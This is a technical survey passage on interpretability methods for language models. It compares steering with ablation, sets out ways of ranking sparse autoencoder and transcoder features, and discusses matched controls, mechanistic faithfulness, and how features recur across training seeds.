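Some researchers respond to null results by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, usually whether or not the feature is active. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used steering to study how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant and the characters it plays. In a preliminary check, ablating a single residual SAE feature "rarely changed the behavior" they knew it was tied to, though they give no figures. They suspect that several features share the same content, and that the model can use other token positions to recover what was removed.

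They therefore pushed each feature's direction up and down by twice its highest recorded activation, at every token, and compared the resulting texts. This revealed effects that ablating one feature could not have shown. For example, pushing certain narrative features down made characters talk like the assistant. Steering in this way avoids the problem of redundancy because a strong enough push on one feature has an effect no matter how many other features carry the same content.

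Steering and ablation test different claims. If a strong push along a "formal style" direction makes a model write formally, the direction can produce formal text, but the model's ordinary formal writing may still depend on other features. Ablation tests what happens when the model loses something it was using.

Steering strength is also a problem. If a feature's highest activation is 10 and its activation on the current token is 3, steering it down by twice the maximum is equivalent to changing its activation from 3 to −17. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that steering takes the model outside its normal range and that they chose the strength by convention. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* prefers ablation because it "has no strength to tune", though this is true only once the researcher has chosen a baseline value.

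As a control, Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers and applied the same criterion for a consistent change in the text. Of these, 36 passed at layer 9, 30 at layer 17 and 20 at layer 22. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a feature does anything special, because strong steering easily produces a visible effect. The kind of change was more informative. Most random directions had no coherent effect across different types of prompt, and none made the model behave more like the assistant.

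They also steered selected features more weakly, by a quarter or half of a typical peak activation, and measured how far this moved the residual stream between its average state when the model answers as the assistant and its average state when it plays a character. The narrative features moved it in the expected directions, and further than random SAE features with similar directions did. Results at these strengths are easier to relate to what the model normally does, but the experiment measured the model's internal state and not the text it produces.

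Steering is most useful when ablating a feature leaves the behaviour unchanged, because it can help distinguish a redundant feature from a pure readout. A modest push on a redundant feature should change the behaviour, since later layers use its direction, while the same push on a pure readout should have no effect. If the behaviour changes, the next step is to find the other features that carry the same content and ablate them all together. Only joint ablation can show whether the model needs that content.

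## Picking the features to ablate and the controls

An ablation tests only the features a researcher selects. A residual SAE may have 16,384 features or more at one layer, so researchers usually select features by ranking them on some score. Two reasonable scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same behaviour.

### Four ways to rank features

One common score is the difference in a feature's average activation between two groups of prompts, such as prompts with plural and singular subjects. Some studies use correlations instead. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* ranks one group of transcoder features by how closely their activations track both the strength of the injected concept and the model's detection of it.

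Researchers who have trained a linear probe can rank features by $w \cdot d$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $d$ is the feature's decoder direction. This measures how much one unit of the feature's activation moves the probe's score.

Attribution uses a gradient, as in the sparse feature circuits method. If $g$ is the gradient of the behaviour $m$ with respect to the residual stream, zeroing a feature with activation $z$ should lower $m$ by about $z\,(d \cdot g)$.

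A researcher can also multiply $d$ by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. This projection, known as the *logit lens*, gives the tokens that the feature promotes directly.

Suppose a layer has four features, and $m$ is the score of "are" minus the score of "is" on prompts with plural subjects.

| Feature | Activation, plural prompts | Activation, singular prompts | $w \cdot d$ | $d \cdot g$ | Direct push towards "are" | Fall in $m$ when zeroed |
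|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| R | 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

Feature P ranks first by difference in activation, Q by the probe, R by attribution and S by the logit lens. Only R has much effect on the answer. P is a pure readout, and S is inactive on these prompts, so ablating S removes nothing.

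R is almost as active on singular prompts, though, so it probably promotes "are" by about the same amount for both kinds of subject and does little to explain how the model tells them apart. To study that distinction, a researcher would set each feature to its value $c$ on singular prompts. The score has to match the edit, so it becomes $(z - c)(d \cdot g)$, which is only 0.8 for R.

### Which ranking suits which dictionary

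Choosing features by differences in activation is risky with residual SAEs, because they have features for whatever the stream contains, whether or not the model uses it. With a transcoder, a difference at least suggests that this MLP responds to the distinction. But a transcoder feature's activation depends on the MLP's input, while ablating the feature removes its contribution to the output.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B's outputs in a word-translation task were "quite robust" to ablating the most active transcoder features. It found causal groups of features for only seven words, among them "dog", "run" and "love". Poor feature selection may not be the only reason ablation had little effect, since other layers could have supplied the same content.

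Probe alignment is a more natural fit for residual SAEs because a probe reads the whole stream. With $r = x + y$, its score splits into

$$w \cdot r = w \cdot x + w \cdot y$$

and the transcoder's features can account only for $w \cdot y$. If that is 0.5 out of a total of 6, even perfectly aligned transcoder features explain little of what the probe detects. Good readouts can also make poor targets for ablation. With 40 active features, the ReSAEs of Poduval and colleagues let a probe identify concepts from five features with 87.9% accuracy, against 84.9% for ordinary SAEs, yet they did worse at removing spurious correlations.

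Attribution suits both dictionaries. Because $y$ enters the stream by plain addition, the gradient of $m$ with respect to $y$ is the same $g$ as for $r$. A residual SAE feature and a transcoder feature at the same layer and position therefore have directly comparable scores. (In Gemma, this holds for the MLP's output after its normalisation.)

The logit lens works best in late layers, where less computation remains between the feature and the output. In early layers, it misses most of a feature's influence, which passes through later components. The lens is particularly useful for transcoder features, because the texts that activate them may not show what they add to the residual stream.

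### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes *input features*, which mainly track patterns in the text, from *output features*, which mainly raise the probability of particular tokens. The paper scores each feature on both roles using the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for it.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, the researchers run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and increase the feature's activation by ten times the activation of the most active feature on that prompt. They then take the listed token that the model ranks highest and weight its probability by its rank.

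In a sample of 100 residual SAE features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between had low scores on both. Few features scored highly on both.

A layer-8 feature that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent text about hair.

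Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a steered text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This result is partly circular, because the output score selects for features that promote those tokens. A better test is an independent benchmark that rates whether the text is fluent, follows instructions and contains the intended concept. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published SAE results, but their own SAEs beat those results even without filtering. Filtering raised their SAEs' score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2 times). *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports still better steering on three models when features are chosen by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token.

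A low output score is no reason to leave a feature out of an ablation. The "primary" feature didn't promote the tokens on its own list, but it clearly affected the output by making the model write "school". Ablating it after the word "primary" might well make "school" less likely. A high output score isn't enough reason to include a feature, because the feature may be inactive on the test prompts, like S in the example.

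Arad and colleagues studied only the residual stream. In a transcoder, a single feature can both detect a pattern in the input and promote particular output tokens. GPT-2's year features, for example, detect some years and promote others, so they could get a low input score even though they respond to a clear pattern.

### Activation matters as well as direction

Tiwari and colleagues also compared several feature rankings in their true-or-false experiment, using each to pick 16 features from the same layer-20 residual SAE. The table gives averages over five runs of 600 statements.

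| How the features were chosen | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both probe alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Probe alignment alone | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Projecting the probe's whole direction out of the residual stream changed 18.1% of the answers, and ablating 16 features chosen with their activations in mind changed nearly as many. Only three of those features are also among the 16 best aligned with the direction. A researcher who tested only the best-aligned 16 could wrongly conclude that the direction has little to do with the answers.

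Ranking by gradient probably did poorly for the same reason. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the average size of $d \cdot g$ without multiplying by activation, which would put S first in the example above. They mention near-zero activation as one possible reason for the weak effect.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) get much better results from gradients by including the activation. They studied one residual SAE for each of GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and kept 1,755 for evaluation.

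Part of their argument is mathematical. Suppose two features always have the same activation, but only the second affects the answer. A probe that reads the first will predict the answer perfectly, even though changing the first does nothing. Ordinary prompts can't reveal this because the features never differ on them. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions, the same differences in activation, correlations and probe weights are compatible with an intervention having any effect, in either direction. Gradients supply the missing information because they come from the model's own computation.

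On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the feature that a statistical importance test ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd feature raised that probability from 34.9% to 40.3%, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both results closely.

Across all single-feature ablations that had an effect, gradients predicted its direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probes were right in 17% to 35%. The probes could score below 50% because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and many features never fired at the final token, the only one the probes read. The average size of the error is a fairer comparison. It was smaller for gradients in every model, by 0.11 to 0.30 standard deviations of the answer's log probability.

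Guo and colleagues also ablated sets of up to ten features on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights, for every model and task. Attribution also did better on average than the importance test in three of the four models, but worse in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers specified this comparison only after seeing their aggregate results. It also ignores the direction of the effect, so a set can score well by including features that hinder the right answer, as the 23rd feature did for "Turkish". Finding the features that support a behaviour requires keeping the sign of the effect.

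Gradients are also only local estimates. They matched the effects of small steering steps almost exactly, and nearly always had the right sign for steps as large as a feature's highest activation. At five times that size, most were off by more than half the predicted effect. They may poorly predict the effects of the large negative multiples that some transcoder experiments use.

### Random features that match

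In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests it in Gemma 2 2B with three types of SAE on the residual stream after layer 12. For each task, the researchers generated 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. They kept every feature active at the final token on at least 90% of the prompts, with a similar requirement within groups of related prompts. This left 4 to 78 features per task and SAE. They ablated each set of features together and preserved the reconstruction error.

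They also ran 20 control ablations for each set, using the same number of other features with similar activation frequency and strength. Each cell shows the accuracy after the targeted ablation, then the average accuracy across the controls.

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier sequence | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
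| Give the label assigned to certain words | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
| Complete a rule about invented words | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translate a word | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

In all 12 combinations, accuracy fell more than in the controls. The smallest fall was 4.3 points, only 2.6 points more than the 1.7-point fall in its control. The same selection rule gave very different results for different dictionaries. For every task, the ReLU set was at least as large as the other two but reduced accuracy the least, perhaps because ReLU SAEs spread the relevant content over more features.

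A ranking by output tokens would probably have missed these features. The answer in the copying task is a different word each time, and ablating one of these features usually changed different tokens on different prompts.

Matching by frequency matters because a random feature is usually inactive. If 80 of 65,536 features are active on a token, ablating ten random features will remove nothing about 99% of the time. The random features in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment matched the other features only in number, and ablating them hardly changed the model's predictions. Their 16 probe-aligned features are a more convincing control, since they made up more of the stream than the 16 shared features did.

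In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ablated residual SAE features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after writing out its reasoning. This lowered the probability of the answer across five models and four datasets. As a control, they ablated equally many features that were active in only one of the two runs, which had almost no effect, even when the removed vectors had similar lengths. Also ablating an equal number of other features from the direct run alongside the shared ones hardly lowered the probability further, so the shared set contained most of what mattered at that position. However, ablating the most strongly active features had a slightly larger effect than ablating the shared ones, so it isn't clear that choosing features because they are shared works better than choosing them by activation strength.

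### When the edits differ in size

When an MLP amplifies a concept, the transcoder feature activates less strongly than the residual SAE feature, so an unmatched control can reverse the result of a comparison between them.

Suppose that removing a random vector lowers the right answer's score by 0.1 per unit of the vector's length, purely through general damage. A researcher ablates a residual SAE feature with activation 12 and a transcoder feature with activation 3, both with unit-length decoder directions, and uses random edits of length 3 as the control for both.

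| | Residual SAE feature | Transcoder feature |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the edit | 12 | 3 |
| Fall in the score | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Fall from a random edit of length 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Effect relative to that control | 5 times | 3 times |
| Fall from a random edit of the same length | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Effect relative to the matched control | 1.25 times | 3 times |

With the shared control, the residual SAE feature looks more important than the transcoder feature. The matched control shows that any edit of the same length would cause most of the SAE feature's effect, while the transcoder feature's effect is three times that of an arbitrary edit of its length.

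A control for ablating a set of features should match the length of the combined edit. Ten features with activation 2 remove a vector of length 20 if their directions are the same, but only about 6.3 if they are perpendicular.

In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) found a reversal like this in real data, using only residual SAEs. The median length of an edit ranged from 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features to 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. Noël compared the rarest features of a trained SAE with equally rare ones from a randomised dictionary, measuring how far each ablation shifted the model's next-token probabilities. The trained features had 0.683 times the effect of the random ones, but 1.687 times the effect per unit of edit length. Both differences were statistically significant, so matching for frequency alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.

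Dividing by length is only a rough correction. Noël measured the shift by KL divergence, which for small edits grows with the square of their length. An edit four times as long has about 16 times the effect, so dividing by length still leaves about a fourfold difference. Drawing controls that match the length of the feature edit avoids the problem.

The controls also need to be at the same token positions. Researchers often ablate a feature at the token where it is most active, but this peak token depends on the dictionary. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights with small differences in training, so that their features corresponded. Between any two SAEs, the peak token matched for only 13.9% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% in Gemma 3 1B. Apparent differences between the SAEs in which features mattered accounted for 7.6% and 11.9% of the variance in effects, but only 0%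 and 2.4% when Noël measured all the SAEs at shared tokens. Transcoder and residual SAE features respond to different vectors, so comparing them at their separate peaks is likely to be at least as misleading.

### Held-out prompts, unrelated tasks and general damage

Ranking thousands of features and then testing the top ones on the same prompts exaggerates their effects. Among 16,384 features that do nothing, about 22 will score more than three standard deviations above average by chance if the noise is normally distributed. Tiwari and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment, ranking features on one half of the statements and ablating them on the other. Ablating the features shared by both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for random features. The groups kept the same order as in the original experiment, but the gap between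 the top two was fairly small.

Even on new prompts, an ablation may damage the model in general and the tested behaviour along with it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) defines a simple measure of this for a small artificial model, called *ablation specificity*. It is the fall in the targeted feature's output divided by the average change in all the others, so a value near 1 indicates general damage. In a language model, the equivalent is to compare the tested behaviour with an unrelated task. If accuracy falls by 20 points on subject-verb agreement and 2 on naming capitals, the ablation is fairly specific, but if accuracy on naming capitals falls by 18, it is not.

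The unrelated task must be one that general damage to the model could disrupt. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, ablating the shared features changed no answers in two of the twelve categories of statement. The researchers suggest that the model initially favoured its answers in those categories by too wide a margin. Almost no damage would change answers with such a wide margin. Comparing changes in scores instead of counting changed answers reduces this problem.

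Cho and colleagues used a narrower test of specificity. They paired each single-word feature with five random features of similar activation and ablated the random features at the same positions. Ablating the random features did not change the word's median rank. This is good evidence that the single-word features are specifically connected to their words, but it doesn't show that the control ablations were harmless, since nobody would expect an unrelated feature to affect that particular word.

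A measure of general damage can also be too lenient. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False", which it did every time. But a model that always answered "False" would pass this check, and the ablation did push the model toward "False". Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The features therefore supported the answer "True", and removing them did not make the model more honest. The researchers also measured the shift in the whole next-token distribution, which was a modest 0.11 nats. Measuring prediction loss on ordinary text would also help, because it can reveal damage that doesn't show up in True-or-False answers.

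## Whether learned features match the model's own computation

A behaviour can depend on an ablated vector even if the model doesn't use that vector as a unit, because training the dictionary determines the boundaries between features.

Suppose the residual stream contains $3A + 3B$, and separate neurons read $A$ and $B$. If the two concepts often occur together, a residual SAE can use one fewer active feature by learning a single direction for $A + B$. Ablating that feature changes the model's output even if the output depends only on $B$. A researcher might then report that the model uses the combined concept, although nothing in the model reads the combination.

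A transcoder can also misidentify what causes the MLP's output. Suppose the MLP reads $A$ and writes $2B$, and $A$ almost always occurs with $C$. A transcoder feature that reads $C$ and writes $2B$ will predict the MLP's output almost perfectly. Ablating this feature removes exactly what the MLP wrote, so the experiment correctly tests whether the model needs that output. But the feature's label will mention $C$, and an attribution graph will link the feature to earlier features that write $C$. If a researcher ablates those earlier features, the transcoder predicts that $B$ will disappear, but the real MLP still reads $A$ and writes $2B$.

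Accurate reconstruction doesn't rule out these problems. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests SAEs on image models with the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, so training could change only which inputs make each feature fire. These SAEs still reproduced 82% to 89% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 90% to 96% for ordinary SAEs, though they needed two to five times as many active features.

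A large effect on the output doesn't show that a feature matches the model's own computation. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, used gradients to estimate the effect of each of the 16,384 features in a residual SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 328 passed the threshold they set. When they replaced the decoder with random directions, 225 passed the same threshold. These are estimates, not ablations, but they suggest that many arbitrary directions would appear to matter.

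### Mechanistic faithfulness

*Mechanistic faithfulness* is the degree to which a replacement model responds to perturbations the way the original model does. Matching outputs do not establish it, because two models can reach the same answer by different steps. The local replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues matches the original exactly on an unperturbed prompt, so testing whether the two models work alike requires perturbing them.

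Ameisen and colleagues therefore made corresponding perturbations in both models and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Let $v$ be the change in the original model, $u$ the change in the replacement and $\rho$ the ratio of their lengths. If the error is relative to the squared length of $v$, then

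$$\frac{\lVert u - v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2} = 1 + \rho^2 - 2\rho\cos\theta$$

With a cosine of 0.8 and equal lengths, this gives exactly 0.4. The two reported figures would thus fit a replacement model whose responses are about the right size but point roughly 37 degrees away from the original's. (They are averages, so this is only a rough picture.)

The discrepancies grow considerably over later layers. The direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate, while its size can become badly wrong. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but their responses were slightly worse in direction and much worse in size. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors cause the errors in size. The original model rescales the stream at every layer, which can limit a growing perturbation, but the local replacement model keeps the divisors fixed.

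A mismatch between learned features and the model's own computation affects the explanation of an ablation's result, but not the result measured in the original model. The explanation is especially affected when it is a path through many layers. Predictions of links between features in neighbouring layers are more reliable than predictions of an early feature's effect ten layers later.

In the per-layer transcoder graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the chain of Copenhagen features into features at layer 1, so its graph no longer shows this mutual reinforcement. If the original model does use mutual reinforcement, the cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read but less faithful.

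Some preliminary evidence suggests that this problem is more general. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two open cross-layer transcoders and found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron in the model. The correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. If resemblance to neurons indicates faithfulness, as their other results suggest it often does, this would be a sign that features that write more to later layers are less faithful.

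### Comparing derivatives

Comparing the derivatives of a transcoder and the MLP takes less compute than perturbing many features. At a given token, the MLP's *Jacobian* is the matrix that gives the change in each coordinate of its output for a small change in each coordinate of its input. If the transcoder predicts the output in the same way that the MLP computes it, their Jacobians should be similar.

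While a feature is active, its activation changes linearly with the input. The transcoder's Jacobian is therefore a sum over active features:

$$J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} d_k\, e_k^{\top}$$

where $d_k$ is the feature's decoder direction and $e_k$ its encoder vector. *Jacobian alignment*, a measure that Shabalin and Piotrowski credit to Lindsey and colleagues, is the cosine between the two matrices with all their entries treated as one long vector.

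For the MLP that reads $A$ and writes $B$, the MLP's Jacobian is a multiple of $BA^{\top}$, and the transcoder's is a multiple of $BC^{\top}$. If $A$ and $C$ are perpendicular, the alignment between the Jacobians is 0, even though both networks write $2B$ whenever $A$ and $C$ occur together. If the encoder vector pointed halfway between $A$ and $C$, the alignment would be 0.71. Penalising a mismatch between the Jacobians during training would push the transcoder towards the right input as well as the right output.

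Derivatives are a limited test because they describe small changes, while an ablation can be large enough to switch neurons on or off. The alignment score also counts every input direction equally, even those along which ordinary text barely varies. Training on ordinary text does little to make a transcoder match the MLP along those directions, so a low score probably overstates how much the mismatch matters in practice.

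### Neuron features

To identify the transcoder features that copy single neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski had to allow for *gated* MLPs, which most recent open models use. In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the input:

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$$

For large positive $g$, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so $a$ is close to $gu$. The gradient of $a$ is about $u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$. When $g$ and $u$ are of similar size, this gradient points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ if $u$ is positive and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ if $u$ is negative. Each neuron therefore counts as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative ones. The two units have different encoder vectors and write in opposite directions.

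A *neuron feature* is a transcoder feature whose encoder vector and decoder direction both closely match those of a single neuron. The cosine threshold is usually 0.6 or 0.7. A feature with an encoder cosine of 0.4 and a decoder cosine of 0.9 does not qualify, because it writes in nearly the same direction as the neuron but responds to different inputs. In a sample of features whose decoder directions closely matched a neuron's, the neuron's activation was an almost perfect predictor of when the feature fired if the encoder cosine was at least 0.7, but only a moderate predictor if it was lower.

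The study covers 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table gives the share of neuron features in six of them, at a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Share of dictionary, later half of layers | Share of active features, earlier half | Share of active features, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (sparser version) | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
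| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2% | 10% | 25% |

Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries but account for much of the activity, because on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. Their share of activity, averaged over the later half of the layers, exceeds 50% in seven of the 13 transcoders, so the study's main claim that they account for more than half of late-layer activity is too general. At a single layer two thirds of the way through each model, with the looser threshold of 0.6, their share ranges from 38% to 83%.

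The derivative comparison makes neuron features look even more important. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder has a Jacobian alignment of about 0.3. The neuron features alone score about the same, while all the other features together score about 0.05. The late layers of all six Gemma transcoders show a similar pattern. Keeping an equal number of the MLP's most active neurons, which requires no training, gives scores 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

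The training objective only loosely determines the features, so two transcoders can be equally accurate while dividing the MLP's work quite differently. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder vectors at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features with an encoder cosine above 0.5 rose from 11% to 92%. Training still converged to the same loss, and did so faster.

### Transcoder features across training runs

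If a feature reflects something in the model, one would expect a second transcoder to find it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, or *seed*. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature with an encoder cosine and a decoder cosine both above 0.7. These are the results for transcoders at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that keep the 64 largest activations:

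| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

Making the dictionary about 32 times larger little more than doubled the number of recurring features. Even the largest dictionary had only about as many recurring features as the MLP has positive and negative units (20,480).

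Most of the features that did not match neurons also had encoder vectors that stayed fairly close to their random starting values. In one of these transcoders, with 262,000 features, the median cosine between their trained and starting vectors was 0.48, compared with about zero for features that matched neurons. An encoder vector that barely changed during training is unlikely to represent anything specific in the model.

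JumpReLU transcoders gave different results. At a width of 262,000, about 67,000 features recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features did not match a neuron. In the one JumpReLU run whose starting weights the researchers had kept, most active features, whether or not they matched neurons, had moved well away from those weights. The researchers do not explain the recurring features that did not match neurons. Most of the open transcoders in the study use JumpReLU, so their non-neuron features cannot all be dismissed as accidents of training.

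### Neurons as an alternative

Although many features are neurons, Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed keeping only the neurons above a threshold. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result when they kept the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and made no other change. The squared reconstruction error was larger than the variance of the MLP's output, so always predicting the mean output would have been more accurate.

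They then trained one linear map per layer, applied to the output of the remaining neurons:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y_{\text{pruned}} + b$$

With this small correction, the pruned neurons changed the model's next-token predictions less than the transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but still reconstructed the MLP's output worse. Adding further terms reduced the reconstruction error without improving the predictions. Some of what a transcoder reproduces therefore seems to have little effect on the model's output.

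However, the comparison somewhat favours the linear map, because the researchers trained it partly to reduce the divergence in the model's predictions, while the transcoders were trained only to reconstruct the MLP's output. A transcoder with the same correction and training might perform as well. In attribution graphs, the Gemma transcoders also explained more of the influence on the output than pruned neurons did at the usual sparsity levels.

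How interpretable neurons are depends on which activations one looks at. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model text excerpts that activate each of two units, then asked it which unit a new excerpt activates. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range. A neuron's weaker activations often form several unrelated groups.

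Single neurons also classified text slightly better than single transcoder features in all eight models the researchers tested. But transcoder features were far better at finding specific phrases such as "social security". The researchers picked the best unit for each of 1,500 two-word phrases in Gemma 3 4B and looked at the text that activated it most. This text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and never for neurons.

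### Ablating features that are not neurons

An ablation experiment on addition shows why features that don't match neurons are hard to interpret. Feucht and colleagues linked addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons at layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream and found 87 in the largest dictionary that others had trained. The decoder directions of 63 features were close to those of the neurons, and the other 24 matched less well.

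| What the researchers removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matching features | 75.2% |
| The same 63, with their sign reversed | 43.7% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 weaker features are artefacts of incomplete training, but their own results complicate this. Removing the 63 closely matching features lowers performance on addition by 19 percentage points, and removing the 24 weaker ones barely changes it, but removing all 87 lowers it by 64 points. The weaker features must therefore contain enough of the neurons' output to support addition when the others are gone. Only ten of the 24 fire on the addition prompts, so a few features make a large difference.

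A feature can thus be an artefact, with no separate mechanism in the MLP, and removing it can still change the model's answer because its vector is part of the MLP's output. If ablating such a feature alone has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter, as with other kinds of redundancy.

Some features that don't match a single neuron may still be better units than the neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 respond, but each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and fire specifically on "red". Among the cases where one of the neurons responds, those where such a feature also fires form a distinct group. This single example fits the idea that transcoders sometimes separate concepts that neurons mix together.

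If ablating a non-neuron feature changes the behaviour, the safest conclusion is that removing the feature's vector affects the behaviour. Claiming that the MLP detects the concept in the feature's label requires more evidence, for example that the feature recurs in a second transcoder or that changing the concept in the MLP's input changes its real output as predicted. For a neuron feature, the researcher can also ablate the neuron and check whether the effects agree.

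### What the reconstruction error contains

The features of a residual SAE can also miss something the model uses. Marks and colleagues severely disrupted their models by removing the reconstruction errors of the residual-stream SAEs. This may be because the errors contain information the task requires, or because the reconstructed stream is so unusual that later layers handle it badly.

One can separate these explanations by replacing the error in the stream with the error from a contrasting sentence, such as one with a plural subject instead of a singular one. If this shifts the model towards the other verb form, the new error contained information about its sentence, because unusual activations alone would not explain a shift towards that particular form. Marks and colleagues estimated the effects of error nodes in this way, and some effects were large enough for the nodes to be included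 in their circuits.

Some of the error probably comes from the SAE itself. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict only about half of the error. They suggest that the predictable half contains features the SAE has not learned, and that the SAE introduces the rest.

An SAE's errors can distort an error-preserving ablation, just as a transcoder's can. Content that the SAE missed stays in the stream, and ablating a wrongly activated feature adds something new to it.

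A transcoder's errors can also hide most of the computation when the text is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in mixed upper and lower case, and the model refused. In their graph, almost all the nodes on the mixed-case words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal features came from. Ablating the few features active on those words would have tested very little of the computation.

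### SAE features across training runs

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests whether ablating a feature in one SAE has the same effect as ablating its closest match in an SAE trained from another seed. The experiments use DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors, so the results may not hold for language models. But ablation is a more direct test than comparing the features' vectors, because two features with the same direction can fire on different parts of an image.

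For each pair of features, the study ablates one and then the other in the original model. If $\delta$ is the change in the model's output from the original feature and $\delta'$ the change from its match, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta\rVert^2}$$

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A matching ablation with the right direction but half the effect would only just pass.

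| Model and layer | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Features that pass with all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

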